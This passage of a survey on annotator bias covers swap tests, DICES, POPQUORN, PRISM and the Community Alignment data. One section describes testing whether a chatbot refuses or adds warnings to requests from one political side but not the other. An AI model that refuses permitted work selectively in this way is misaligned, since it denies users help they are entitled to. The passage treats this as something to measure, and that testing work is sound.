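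### Swapping the group or party named in a text

Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Social Biases of Crowd Workers using Counterfactual Queries*, propose a bias score based on paired items, which differ only in the group they mention. An annotator might rate the toxicity of "Women are such hypocrites" and, much later, "Men are such hypocrites". For n such pairs, the annotator's bias score is

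(1/n) × the sum of |rating of original − rating of swapped version|.

A score of zero means the annotator rated both versions of every pair the same. The developer can exclude annotators whose scores exceed a threshold or give their labels less weight. No expert has to decide the correct rating, so experts' biases can't affect the score.

However, the vertical bars in the formula remove the direction of each difference, and this makes carelessness look like prejudice. The following invented ratings run from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very toxic), with the version about women first:

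| Annotator | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Bias score | Average difference with direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter about insults to women | 4, 3 | 3, 2 | 5, 4 | 2, 1 | 1 | +1 |
| Inconsistent | 4, 3 | 2, 3 | 5, 4 | 1, 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Chooses 3 every time | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 0 | 0 |

The first two annotators get the same score, although only one consistently treats the groups differently. The third gets a perfect score without reading anything. Keeping the direction of the differences would separate the first two, and ordinary attention checks could catch the third. The developer would still need more pairs, because four are too few to distinguish a pattern from chance.

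Ghai and colleagues suggest placing the two versions far apart and changing irrelevant details so that annotators don't notice the test. In their example, annotators predict whether a convicted burglar will reoffend. The original version describes a 44-year-old Black man named Melvin Stewart, and the swapped version describes a 43-year-old white man named William Mulligan. But names can suggest class or age as well as race, so a difference in ratings could partly reflect those impressions.

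Swapping party names works better for testing how annotators judge wording and tone than how they judge facts. "The Republican senator voted against the bill" may be true while the same sentence about a Democrat is false, so an annotator who knows the vote could fairly rate the two differently.

Adding 20 swapped versions to a batch of 200 items increases the number of labels by 10%. Ghai and colleagues expected their test to be harder to manipulate than a survey, but they had not yet tried it on annotators.

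### Reminders to set opinions aside

Reminding annotators to ignore their opinions is easy. Spinde, Rudnitckaia and colleagues (2021) did so in *MBIC*, for which 784 Americans labeled 1,700 sentences from news articles as biased or impartial. Annotators also had to answer a question correctly to show they had understood the guidelines. Ten people judged each sentence.

Agreement was low, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.21, and 149 sentences had no majority for either label. People with similar political views agreed more with one another, especially liberals, who were the largest group. The instruction therefore didn't remove the connection between politics and labels. Spinde and colleagues had no comparison group without the instruction, so it may still have weakened the connection. Equity norms had a similarly limited effect in the hiring experiment by Lindner, Graser and Nosek.

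The pay scheme may also have worked against the reminder. Annotators highlighted the words that made a sentence biased. They earned a small bonus for each word that at least one other person also highlighted and paid a small penalty for each word that nobody else did. The penalty discourages people from highlighting everything, but in an unbalanced pool it costs the minority more.

Suppose that eight of the ten annotators are liberals and two are conservatives, and that 40% of conservatives and 5% of liberals notice a word that offends conservatives. A conservative who highlights it has a 40% chance of finding no match and losing money. A liberal who highlights a word that offends liberals in the same way has only a 2.5% chance. To avoid the penalty, conservatives would have to guess what liberals consider biased, regardless of any instructions about personal preferences.

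### Accountability to a partner

People may be more careful if they have to answer for their judgements to someone they can see. *PairWise*, by Thebault-Spieker, Venkatagiri and colleagues, describes a website built on this idea. Two annotators work on the same social media post at the same time. Each sees the other's mouse movements, answers and profile, which can include political affiliation. They decide whether the post is political, choose the guideline that applies and write a short reason.

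The researchers planned to compare this arrangement with one based on the 2019 experiment by Hube and colleagues. Some pairs would know each other's politics and others would remain anonymous. The test material was a set of Facebook advertisements that a US House committee had published while investigating Russian interference in the 2016 election. The description of PairWise does not yet include results, so it supports the reasoning behind the method but not its effectiveness.

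In *Does Exposure to Diverse Perspectives Mitigate Biases in Crowdwork?*, Duan, Ho and Yin report two sets of randomised trials on discussion between annotators. Talking with someone of a different perspective reduced bias in some tasks but not in others. They found no conclusive evidence that such a partner helped more than one with a similar perspective. A developer who pays for politically mixed pairs may therefore gain nothing over ordinary pairs.

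Working in pairs makes each label less independent. Draws and colleagues warn in their checklist that annotators who can see other people's judgements may follow them. Two matching labels from PairWise could mean that both people reached the same conclusion or that one copied the other. Recording each person's answer before they see their partner's would prevent copying, but it would also remove some of the pressure that is supposed to make them careful.

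Pairing also takes more time, because the first annotator to arrive has to wait for a partner and the faster one has to wait after each post. On a platform that pays by the task, this waiting would be unpaid unless the developer paid for it separately. Annotators would also reveal their politics to a stranger.

### Asking annotators to reflect on their position

In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked 30 annotators to explain how their background influenced their judgements of fairness. The researchers wanted to record each annotator's perspective along with the label rather than remove it. Participants first described their ethnicity, gender and abilities, and how these had affected their lives. They then rated the fairness of two advertisements, one for a job and one for beauty products, highlighted the relevant passages and connected each to a part of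 their identity.

Different parts of the annotators' backgrounds mattered for different texts. One African woman mentioned her gender when she criticised the job advertisement, but her ethnicity when she criticised the promotion of fair skin. A dataset that recorded only her gender and ethnicity would not show which had affected a particular label.

Some participants noticed limits to their knowledge. One wrote that she had no "first-hand understanding of disability challenges". Others reconsidered their ratings, including a woman who rated the job advertisement very fair but then pointed out that requiring native English speakers could exclude fluent non-native speakers. Reflection can therefore help annotators notice considerations they miss when labelling quickly.

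The explanations were not always reliable. In a comment on the beauty products, the woman who had reconsidered her rating chose the category "gender" but wrote mainly that people on low incomes could not afford them. Some participants gave one-word answers or wrote about something else. Arzberger and colleagues interpret these answers as a refusal to put in more effort, although confusion or haste could also explain them.

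Participants were paid £9 an hour and took 32 minutes on average for the two texts, which comes to £4.80 per person or £2.40 per text. At that rate, three labels for each of 1,000 texts would take 800 hours and cost £7,200, though annotators would not need to repeat the introductory exercises for every text. In follow-up interviews with five participants, one described painful childhood memories and another felt guilty about her advantages as a white person. An employer would have to treat these effects as part of the job's demands, alongside exposure to disturbing material.

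The study didn't compare reflective annotators with others or measure whether their labels became less biased. It used two texts chosen for their obvious references to gender and appearance, so it provides little evidence of how the method would work on thousands of ordinary items. The method may suit a small number of difficult cases, particularly when a developer wants to know why people disagree.

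### Testing the model's answers for slant

Besides applying these controls to annotators, a developer can test the finished model. The swap test that Ghai and colleagues adapted for people came from research on the fairness of computer models. To use it on a chatbot, the developer writes pairs of requests that differ only in the side they favour, such as one for an essay supporting stricter gun laws and one for an essay opposing them. If the chatbot writes a confident essay for one side but refuses or adds warnings for the other, its answers are slanted.

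The number of pairs determines how small a slant the test can find. If a model fulfils 95 of 100 requests from one side and 80 of 100 from the other, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the true rates were 95% and 92%, the developer would need about 1,000 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Generating the answers takes little effort, but someone has to write fair pairs and judge the results.

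Counting refusals requires little judgement, but the biases that affect labels can also affect a decision about which of two essays is more persuasive. A judge may call an essay neutral because they agree with it, and a panel of moderates may miss a mild slant. The developer can recruit judges from both sides and report their verdicts separately, but it then has the expense of balancing a pool again.

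Using another model as the judge saves money, but its judgments may not match people's opinions. Weerasooriya and colleagues asked an early version of ChatGPT to predict what supporters of each party would find offensive. Its predictions agreed more with the majority verdict of nine automatic classifiers than with the human annotators. Newer models may do better, but a developer would need answers from real supporters of each party to find out.

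Testing the model also can't show where a slant comes from. Grok's shift to the right, for example, probably came more from its system prompt than from the tutors' labels. A developer that wants to correct the labels still has to examine how the annotators made them. But testing the model is a more direct way to find out whether users receive balanced answers than any check on the annotators, because the model's answers reflect the labels, the rest of the training and the system prompt.

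## DICES and the effect of rater demographics on safety ratings

Annotators' labels can vary with their politics, and may also vary with experiences that go with age, gender or ethnicity. Google built the DICES dataset to measure such differences (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023, *DICES Dataset*). The paper avoids calling them bias, because a chatbot has to work for a varied public and disagreement about safety may show what different users need. In the main part of the dataset, 123 people in the United States each rated the same 350 chatbot conversations, whereas most labelling projects use three to five people per conversation.

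The conversations came from people trying to provoke the chatbot into an unsafe answer. Annotators judged its last reply by answering 16 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political views and breaches of company policy. A single "yes" made the overall rating "unsafe". About 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

Google wanted ten people in each of 12 combinations of age group and ethnicity. The final pool was less even, partly because the researchers excluded 19 people for careless work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. They excluded 14 of the 61 men but only 5 of the 62 women. Of the 104 people who remained, 49 belonged to Generation Z, the youngest age group. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) lists unusually frequent disagreement with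 others as one reason for suspecting an annotator. The researchers checked each suspect's answers by hand, but this filter, like the BeaverTails trial, may have removed some honest dissenters.

The annotators' pay is unknown. In their paper's checklist, Aroyo and colleagues state that they report the hourly wage, but the section they cite contains no figure. The consent form provides for an "incentive" that "is not compensation". Homan and colleagues describe the annotators as paid contractors whose wages complied with living-wage laws. They say that privacy concerns prevent them from giving the amount, though an average hourly rate would be unlikely to identify anyone. At the median of two minutes per conversation, the job took nearly 12 hours.

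### Splitting a rating into its parts

Some conversations are worse than others, and some annotators are stricter than others. To compare groups, researchers have to separate these influences. A simplified version of the model that Homan and colleagues use is

rating = overall average + conversation + group + individual + remainder,

or in symbols

y = μ + c + g + a + e.

Here c is how much harsher or milder the ratings of this conversation are than average, g is how far the annotator's group departs from the average, and a is how far the annotator departs from their group. The remainder e contains slips, moods and anything peculiar to one person's reaction to one conversation. If the parts are independent, their variances (the average squared distance from the mean) add up:

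Var(y) = Var(c) + Var(g) + Var(a) + Var(e).

In the following made-up ratings, four annotators from two groups score two conversations for harm on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Annotator | Conversation 1 | Conversation 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (group A) | 90 | 38 | 64 |
| Amir (group A) | 58 | 30 | 44 |
| Beth (group B) | 70 | 42 | 56 |
| Ben (group B) | 62 | 10 | 36 |
| Average | 70 | 30 | 50 |

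The conversations lie 20 points above and below the overall average, which gives a variance of 20² = 400. Group A averages 54 and group B 46, so each is 4 points from the middle and the variance is 16. Each annotator is 10 points from their group's average, which gives 100. What remains in each cell is 6 points in one direction or the other, or 36. The total is 552:

| Part | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
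| Conversation | 400 | 72.5% |
| Group | 16 | 2.9% |
| Individual | 100 | 18.1% |
| Remainder | 36 | 6.5% |

All four people rated both conversations, so the severity of the conversations cancels out, leaving a difference of 8 points between the groups. If group A had rated only the first conversation and group B only the second, the averages would have been 74 and 26. Most of that 48-point gap would come from the conversations, but a researcher with only those four ratings could not tell that. Google had every rater rate every conversation to avoid this problem.

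The 8-point difference is a weak predictor of how strict any one person is. Beth, from the milder group, is stricter than Amir, from the harsher one. A guess at an annotator's average would typically be off by 10.8 points (the square root of 100 + 16) without knowing their group, and by 10 points knowing it. If the groups were large and followed bell curves with these same averages and spread, a random member of group A would be stricter than a random member of group B 71% of the time.

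More annotators would make the group difference more certain without making it more informative about individuals. With 1,000 people per group, researchers could reliably distinguish even a 2-point difference from chance, but a random member of the stricter group would be stricter than a random member of the other group only 56% of the time.

### Which groups differed in DICES

Homan and colleagues illustrate the differences with a conversation in which a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Of the 23 Black annotators, 70% rated this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 white annotators. Women and men differed much less, at 61% and 55%.

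The history of racist violence against Black Americans makes the gap easy to understand. The gap is less convincing as statistical evidence, because the researchers chose the example. A gap this large would arise by chance in about one in 50 conversations, so a set of 350 would contain around seven such gaps even if the two groups had identical views.

For their main analysis, Homan and colleagues combined these 350 conversations with 990 others from DICES. The combined data came from 252 annotators in the United States and India. Ethnicity alone made little difference. Men in most ethnic groups had less than a 12.5% chance of rating a conversation unsafe when the other characteristics were equal. Gender alone probably had some effect, but the estimated probability that the effect was large was only 38%.

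Differences were clearer when the researchers considered race and gender together. South Asian women were substantially more likely than white men or women to withhold a "safe" rating. East Asian women were an estimated 53.5% less likely than white men to rate a conversation unsafe, so if a white man had a 12% chance of giving that rating, an East Asian woman would have about a 6% chance. Comparing all Asian annotators with all white annotators would combine these opposite tendencies and could show no difference.

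Several of the other results are shaky:

- Many of the South Asian annotators probably worked in India. The model has no separate term for country, so it can't distinguish the effect of ethnicity from that of living there.
- For Indigenous annotators, the estimated chance of an "unsafe" rating rose from 20% for harmless conversations to 53% for extreme ones, while for white annotators it rose by only 11 percentage points. There were ten Indigenous annotators.
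- Homan and colleagues call Indigenous annotators without a college education "a staggering 3.12 times more likely" than white annotators to report unsafe content. The plausible range runs from 0.79 to 15.71, which includes no difference at all.
- On age, the paper contradicts itself. In one passage older annotators give fewer "safe" ratings, and in the discussion younger annotators are the ones more likely to answer "unsafe".

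Groups also differed in how much their members agreed with one another, though the ranking depends on the measure. Latino annotators had the highest agreement on a measure that corrects for chance, and white annotators had the highest on two measures that don't. Correcting for chance matters when a group rarely flags anything, because two people who each flag 10% of conversations at random will give the same label 82% of the time.

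The overall share of variation due to demographics is hard to work out from the published figures. A model based only on which annotator rated which conversation accounts for 58.8% of the variation. Adding ethnicity, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection raises this to 60.4%. But this 1.6-point increase understates the role of groups, because a model without group terms counts group differences as differences between individuals. In the made-up ratings above, leaving out the group would raise the individual part from 100 to 116.

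Demographics and phase account for 28.1% without any information about individual raters, but that figure probably overstates the role of demographics. The last phase included more unsafe conversations by design, so part of the 28.1% reflects differences in the conversations rather than the raters.

A larger disagreement in the dataset, unrelated to demographics, is between the annotators and Google's own safety experts, who also labelled the 350 conversations. The annotators' majority vote contradicted the experts on 34% of the conversations. On 30% of the conversations, the experts chose "unsafe" and the majority chose "safe". The choice between experts and paid annotators may therefore change more of a test set's labels than a moderate shift in the annotators' mix of ages or ethnicities.

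### From the group to the person

The ecological fallacy is the assumption that a particular person behaves like the average member of their group. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested how much group membership helps a computer model predict individual labels. They used 111,780 toxicity ratings that 5,002 Americans gave to online comments.

Their basic model had a separate component for each annotator, trained on that person's own ratings. A second version added components shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. The researchers also built a control in which they shuffled people between groups at random. If real groups carry useful information, the version with real groups should beat the control. These are the results for gender, on a scale where 100 is perfect:

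| Annotators | Individuals only | Real groups added | Shuffled groups added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Non-binary people | 56.3 | 56.8 | 58.0 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and the same was true of the other three characteristics.

The model's access to each annotator's own ratings helps explain this. In the made-up example, a researcher knows how severe a conversation is and sees one rating by a new annotator. From that rating and the overall average, the researcher can estimate the annotator's strictness with a typical error of 5.2 points. Adding the annotator's group reduces the error to 5.1. Orlikowski and colleagues had about 22 ratings per person, so group information could add even less.

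The experiment therefore doesn't show that groups are alike. Orlikowski and colleagues point out that group averages can still be a useful starting point, for instance when nothing else is known about a person. They left out ethnicity and looked at one characteristic at a time, so they would have missed a pattern like the one among East and South Asian women. They also expect groups to matter more when the comments are about those groups, but their data covered toxicity of every kind.

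### Group differences in other data

Pei and Jurgens's *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* presents POPQUORN, a dataset of 45,000 labels by 1,484 people. The annotators matched the American population in sex, age and race, and earned $12 an hour. In one task, 262 of them rated how offensive they found Reddit comments on a scale from 1 to 5.

Black annotators gave higher ratings than every other racial group, and people in their early sixties gave higher ratings than younger people. Men's and women's ratings did not differ significantly. Each annotator rated about 50 comments, and the statistical model accounted for differences between comments but not for stable differences between annotators, so 50 ratings from one strict person counted as if they came from 50 strict people. This makes the group differences look more certain than they are.

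The size of the problem depends on how consistent people are. If 10% of the variation left after accounting for comments and groups came from individuals' general strictness, the true margin of error would be √(1 + 49 × 0.1) = 2.4 times the reported one. The table shows the ratio of each difference to its standard error, which has to exceed about 2 in either direction to be statistically significant:

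| Comparison | Difference in rating | Ratio as reported | Ratio if corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and Asian annotators | +0.18 | 4.1 | 1.7 |
| White and Asian annotators | −0.10 | −2.8 | −1.1 |
| Hispanic and Asian annotators | −0.41 | −5.2 | −2.1 |
| Ages 60–64 and the youngest group | +0.31 | 6.2 | 2.5 |
| Women and men | −0.02 | −1.1 | −0.4 |

The differences for Hispanic annotators and for people in their early sixties would remain after this correction, but two others would not. The 10% figure is an assumption that anyone with the public data could check.

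Pei and Jurgens also compared their annotators' average scores with the comments' original scores. The correlation was 0.66 for white annotators and about 0.4 for Black and Asian annotators, so they infer that the original annotators were probably white. Group size could produce much of this gap. Each comment received 8.7 ratings on average, perhaps six from white annotators and one from a Black annotator, and an average of six ratings is less noisy than a single rating. Agreement among the annotators was low (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.29), so if single ratings had a correlation of 0.40 with the original scores, averages of six would have a correlation of about 0.63.

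POPQUORN also includes a reading test, and scores varied with race, age and education. Pei and Jurgens link this to unequal access to education in the United States. Some group differences in labels may likewise come from how easily people understand a text or the instructions rather than from what they value.

For images, the wording of the question also affected ratings. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 people from 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity to rate 1,000 pictures that AI generated from provocative prompts. They rated how harmful they found each picture and how harmful they thought others would find it. They consistently expected more harm to others than to themselves, and the size of this gap varied between demographic groups. Two groups could therefore agree on one question and disagree on the other. A developer who asks only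 whether a picture is "harmful" doesn't know which question people are answering.

Each picture received about 32 ratings, or roughly one from each of the 30 combinations. That is enough to compare groups across all the pictures, but not to tell what young Black women, for example, thought of any one picture.

In 5,372 optional comments, annotators gave reasons that the rating form did not capture. They mentioned fear more often than any other emotion, sometimes about pictures they did not consider harmful. A picture of a sleeping man covered in red paint troubled people because the paint looked like blood. The comments are a less balanced sample than the ratings, since a third of the annotators wrote none and 90 people wrote at least a third of the comments.

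*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, a paper by Apple researchers, reanalyzes DICES to find out which harms each group weighs. The researchers listed the concepts present in each conversation, such as a false factual claim or a change of subject, then had a program find simple rules that reproduced each group's majority label, and compared the rules.

One rule, which appeared for millennials but not for older annotators, flagged conversations in which someone presents a falsehood as true and the chatbot responds kindly and changes the subject. The rule came from a conversation in which a user insists that the Earth is flat and the chatbot later asks whether the user has seen Mount Everest. Another rule differed by education: college-educated annotators objected when the chatbot seemed to recommend tea for a cough, but those with less education did not.

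Both examples are plausible, but each rests on a single conversation, and with 350 conversations and several groups, some contrasts like these will arise by chance. The Apple team also used all 123 annotators, including the 19 whom Google had excluded for poor work. Some disagreement came from annotators who mistakenly marked a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, although the instructions told them to judge only the chatbot's reply. If this mistake is more common in one group, it looks like a difference in values.

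The same analysis suggests that majority voting favours the largest demographic groups. Most groups had rules that flagged conversations the overall majority had labelled safe, and the rules of the largest group in each category overlapped most with the majority's. The researchers suggest adding the smaller groups' rules to the majority's. That would protect groups who see more danger than the majority but could not help those who see less, because each rule can only make a label stricter. If five groups each flagged a different 5% of conversations, the combined rules would flag 25%.

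### Why the size of the effect varies

Evidence that demographics matter less for safety comes from Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*. They used annotators' characteristics to predict ratings in five datasets and recorded the largest coefficient, meaning the biggest change in the predicted rating that went with any one characteristic:

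| Dataset | Annotators | Characteristic with the largest coefficient | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (DICES) | 123 | Race | 0.559 |
| Offensiveness (POPQUORN) | 262 | Age | 1.351 |
| Politeness (POPQUORN) | 506 | Race | 1.427 |
| Toxicity | 17,172 | Age | 2.056 |
| Doctors' communication with patients | 589 | Age | 2.528 |

Xu and colleagues think the signal is weak in DICES because harmfulness is a complex judgement. The different rating scales could also explain part of the contrast. If the coefficients are in each dataset's own units and the safety ratings run from 0 to 2, as in the analysis by Homan and colleagues, the DICES coefficient of 0.559 is 28% of the range. The offensiveness coefficient of 1.351 is 34% of its 1-to-5 range, which is not much more.

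The size of the coefficients also depends on the statistical model. Pei and Jurgens analysed the same offensiveness ratings, and their largest coefficient for age was 0.309, less than a quarter of the one Xu and colleagues report. Comparing the largest coefficients also favours datasets with many small groups, where one or two unusual people can produce an extreme value. The toxicity data has 2,535 combinations of characteristics and DICES has 48.

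The task can also hide differences between groups of annotators. DICES covers topics from race to medicine, and more than 40% of its conversations are harmless. If Black and white annotators differed by 34 percentage points on one conversation in 20 and agreed on the rest, their average difference would be 1.7 points. The average difference would be much larger in a study of insults aimed at a particular group.

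Asking 16 questions adds noise, because an annotator who wrongly answers "yes" 1% of the time, independently for each question, will mark 15% of safe conversations unsafe. Such errors increase the remainder in the formula above, so group differences account for a smaller share of the variation.

The number of raters per item limits what researchers can detect. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, had ten annotators choose between two courses of action in each of 2,262 social dilemmas, such as whether to book a bargain trip before checking one's savings. They count agreement by at least eight as a consensus. If the public were evenly divided on a dilemma, ten randomly chosen people would reach that level 11% of the time. Dividing ten people by ethnicity would leave two or three in each group, so a real difference between groups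 on any one dilemma would be very hard to detect.

Studies that seem to conflict may address different questions. Pei and Jurgens asked whether group averages differ, while Orlikowski and colleagues asked whether group membership improves a prediction about someone whose ratings are already known. In the made-up example, group averages differ, but group membership barely improves the prediction.

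How a model uses group membership also matters. Xu and colleagues built a prediction model that sends each rating to specialised components according to the annotator's characteristics. On the full toxicity dataset that Orlikowski and colleagues had sampled, it outperformed every competing model in every demographic group. On DICES it did worse, and a general language model got the best results. The competing models also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of demographic information.

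The evidence suggests that average safety ratings differ moderately between demographic groups, depending on the topic and on combinations of characteristics. Ratings differ much more between people in the same group. A developer has good reason to avoid a pool drawn mostly from one group, but little reason to expect a particular annotator to match their group's average.

### Quotas and the people who fill them

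Researchers often respond to group differences with quotas, as Google did when it reserved places by age and ethnicity. One objection is that quotas treat people as spokespeople for their group. If a developer hires a Black annotator to supply "the Black perspective", the annotator may feel obliged to guess what other Black people would say, and the developer may mistake one person's opinion for a community's. Quotas are also statistically unsound if individuals differ more within groups than between them.

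The categories can be artificial. To protect anonymity, Homan and colleagues combined four Middle Eastern or North African annotators, one who chose "other" and two who preferred not to give their race into one group of seven. This group was an estimated 2.6 times more likely than white annotators to withhold a "safe" rating, but that estimate can't be attributed to any one of the groups it combines. The researchers acknowledge a similar problem with their Indigenous category, which covers peoples with very different languages and cultures.

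Defenders of quotas can reply that a quota describes the pool and implies nothing about its individual members. Aroyo and colleagues treat demographic categories as "proxies for social experiences" that are hard to measure directly. A proxy can be useful on average even if it fails for many individuals. Without quotas, the pool still reflects particular groups, but which groups is left to chance.

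This reply is stronger when each group has more annotators. In the lynching-tree conversation, 30% of the Black annotators did not answer "unsafe". A developer with only one Black annotator would have had a 30% chance of recording no "unsafe" rating from that group. With three, the chance of fewer than two "unsafe" ratings would have been 22%. With 23, the developer can see that most Black annotators answered "unsafe" but a substantial minority did not, so no single annotator has to represent the group.

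But large quotas are expensive. At two minutes per conversation and POPQUORN's rate of $12 an hour, 123 annotators cost $49 per conversation, compared with $1.20 for a panel of three. Homan and colleagues recommend that developers who can't afford more labels have more people rate each conversation and give each person fewer to rate. For the price of 1,000 conversations rated by three annotators each, a developer could have 100 conversations rated by 30 each. That is too few to train most models but enough for a test set that shows where groups disagree.

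Recruiting by ethnicity also means asking people for sensitive information. Google surveyed annotators about race, sexual orientation and disability, and let them decline any question. A developer could instead ask about experience relevant to a given item, such as whether someone has been a target of racist abuse. This would include people missed by a demographic quota, without assuming that everyone in a category has had the same experience. But it would also mean asking people who may need the job to disclose something even more personal.

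## PRISM and the differences between countries

Google recruited the DICES annotators in the United States and India and chose the conversations they rated. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 participants born in 75 countries chose for themselves what to discuss with 21 language models and scored the answers. The resulting 8,011 conversations show that the choice of participants changes which models rank highest, but they are weaker evidence of why.

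### Recruitment and pay

Kirk and colleagues recruited through Prolific and paid £9 an hour in every country, whereas the GENDIS project paid its Indian annotators less than a third of the top Kenyan rate. The approximate costs Kirk and colleagues list come to £9.90 a person, and the task took 70 minutes on average, so the real rate may have been nearer £8.50 an hour. Participants who dropped out partway through a stage got nothing for that stage.

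Nearly half of PRISM's participants lived in the United States or Britain, because the researchers wanted samples that roughly matched the census in those two countries. Elsewhere they depended on which fluent English speakers were available and still lived in the country where they were born. All 6,584 people in Africa on Prolific who met those criteria were in South Africa. PRISM's African sample is therefore mostly South African, and its Middle Eastern sample is almost entirely Israeli.

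Asia is the least covered of the large regions. Sixty participants were born there, but only 18 lived there, 11 in Japan and seven in South Korea. At least 42 of the 60 had therefore moved away, despite the screening. Nobody in the dataset lived in India, Kenya or the Philippines, where intermediaries recruit many annotators.

### Scoring and ranking the models

The researchers asked each participant for six conversations: two about anything, two about something that reflected their values and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered the opening message, and participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a number from 1 to 100, which participants did not see. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model. Participants received no guidelines on what makes an answer good, so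 the scores are descriptive in the sense used by Röttger, a co-author of PRISM.

One person's 70 may be another's 85, so average scores are hard to compare. For their ranking, Kirk and colleagues counted how often each model outscored each of the others in the same person's ratings. They then imagined a walker who moves from model to model and is more likely to move to a model that usually beats the current one. A model's score is the share of time the walker spends there in the long run. If there were only two models and one won 60% of the contests, the walker would spend 60% of the time at that model.

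The models' ranking varied between groups of participants. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants from the United States than overall. A small Llama model from Meta fell seven places among people born in Asia, and Mistral 7B, from the French company Mistral, rose seven places among those born in Africa.

These shifts are weak evidence about whole regions. In repeated random samples of 100 participants, the top ten models were fairly even, so chance alone can reorder them in a group of that size. The Asian group was smaller still, with at most 60 people, most of whom lived outside Asia.

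### Choosing a topic and judging an answer

A model can rank differently in two countries because people there ask about different subjects, and the model may be better at some subjects than others. It can also rank differently because people score the same answer to the same question differently, and only this second reason involves a disagreement about what a good answer is.

The first can reverse a ranking by itself. In this invented example, everyone in both countries gives the same score to the same kind of answer:

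| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Answers about recipes | 80 | 70 |
| Answers about abortion | 50 | 65 |
| Average in country A (80% recipes, 20% abortion) | 74 | 69 |
| Average in country B (20% recipes, 80% abortion) | 56 | 66 |

Country A prefers model X and country B prefers model Y, though no two people disagree about anything.

Usually both effects are present, and a simple calculation can separate them. Let w be the share of a country's conversations on a topic and s the average score there. The gap between the countries' averages is the sum, over all topics, of

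(w_A − w_B) × (s_A + s_B)/2 + (s_A − s_B) × (w_A + w_B)/2.

The first term is the effect of topic choice and the second is the effect of judgement. Suppose both countries give a model 80 for recipes, but A gives it 60 for abortion and B gives it 40. With the same topic shares as before, the averages are 76 and 48. Topic choice accounts for 18 points of the 28-point gap and judgement for 10, so a developer who attributed the whole gap to country B's values would be wrong about most of it.

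PRISM contains evidence of both effects. Kirk and colleagues sorted 70% of the opening messages into 22 topics and tested whether people's gender, age, region of birth, ethnicity or religion predicted which topics they raised. About 11% of the relationships were statistically significant, compared with the 1% expected by chance. Americans asked about abortion more often than participants from any other region. Older people raised elections and travel more often than younger people did.

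The subject of a conversation also affected how the models ranked. Zephyr 7B, a small open model, did very well in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones, and Claude 2 did the opposite. To limit this effect, PRISM compared regions using 6,669 conversations, with equal numbers of each type. This balances the types but not the topics within them. An American asked to discuss something controversial might choose abortion, while a Chilean might choose the pension system, so the regional rankings still reflect people's choice of topic as well as their judgement of the models.

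The best evidence on judgement comes from participants who happened to ask the same question. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked in some form whether God exists. Preferences still differed where the dialogue was the same, which shows that individuals judge identical answers differently. However, the groups are far too small to compare countries.

### Offensiveness in 21 countries

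Researchers can remove the effect of topic choice by assigning people texts to judge. *D3CODE* (2024) did this for offensive language, with 4,309 participants of different ages and genders in 21 countries. It averaged about 205 people per country and 540 in each of its eight regions, so its regional comparisons use much larger groups than PRISM's.

The researchers also measured participants' moral values, because they attribute much of the disagreement over offensiveness to these values and to local norms about acceptable speech. Psychologists commonly distinguish values such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In every country, some people care a great deal about authority and may be offended by a joke about a religious leader, while others put care first and may object more to a joke about a disabled child.

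Moral values give a developer a more specific basis for recruiting raters than nationality does. If two countries' ratings differ mainly because one has more people who value authority highly, recruiting such people anywhere would recover part of the missing view. But recruits from elsewhere might not recognise a local slur, whatever their moral values. A link between values and ratings also doesn't prove that the values cause the ratings, since a religious upbringing could shape both.

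### When every answer is alike

People can only choose between the answers that models offer them. Kirk and colleagues point out that the models in PRISM had already been trained to follow particular norms, so participants could not express a preference for anything very different. Even the most popular model in the American sample had only a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice when shown beside three others, compared with 25% if all four had been equally popular.

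*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduces Meta's Community Alignment dataset, compares the preferences of people surveyed in five countries with the default answers of a range of language models. People's preferences varied substantially more than the answers did. The paper calls the sameness of the models' answers an "algorithmic monoculture".

Preference labels are less informative when the answers being compared are similar, even if the annotator pool is diverse. Suppose 40% of people in a country want advice on a family quarrel to stress duty to one's parents, and a model's answers do so 5% of the time. The chance that at least one of four independent answers stresses duty is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. In the other 81.5% of cases, those people have to choose between answers they don't want. They may choose by length or tone, and a reward model trained on those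 choices will learn nothing about duty.

To fix this, the researchers use negatively correlated sampling. A system prompt has the model write a set of answers that express contrasting values, so if one answer leans one way, another is more likely to lean the other way. In the example, every set could then include an answer that stresses duty, and the 40% would show up in the labels.

The researchers collected the Community Alignment dataset this way and made it public. They present the method as a very simple first step and expect its most meaningful test to come from later work with the dataset. The dataset covers only five countries and five languages, though they note that almost all earlier preference datasets are only in English. The monoculture finding is about default answers. A model that gives the same advice everywhere by default may still give different advice when asked to, and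 the remedy relies on this.

### Separate labels for safety and local custom

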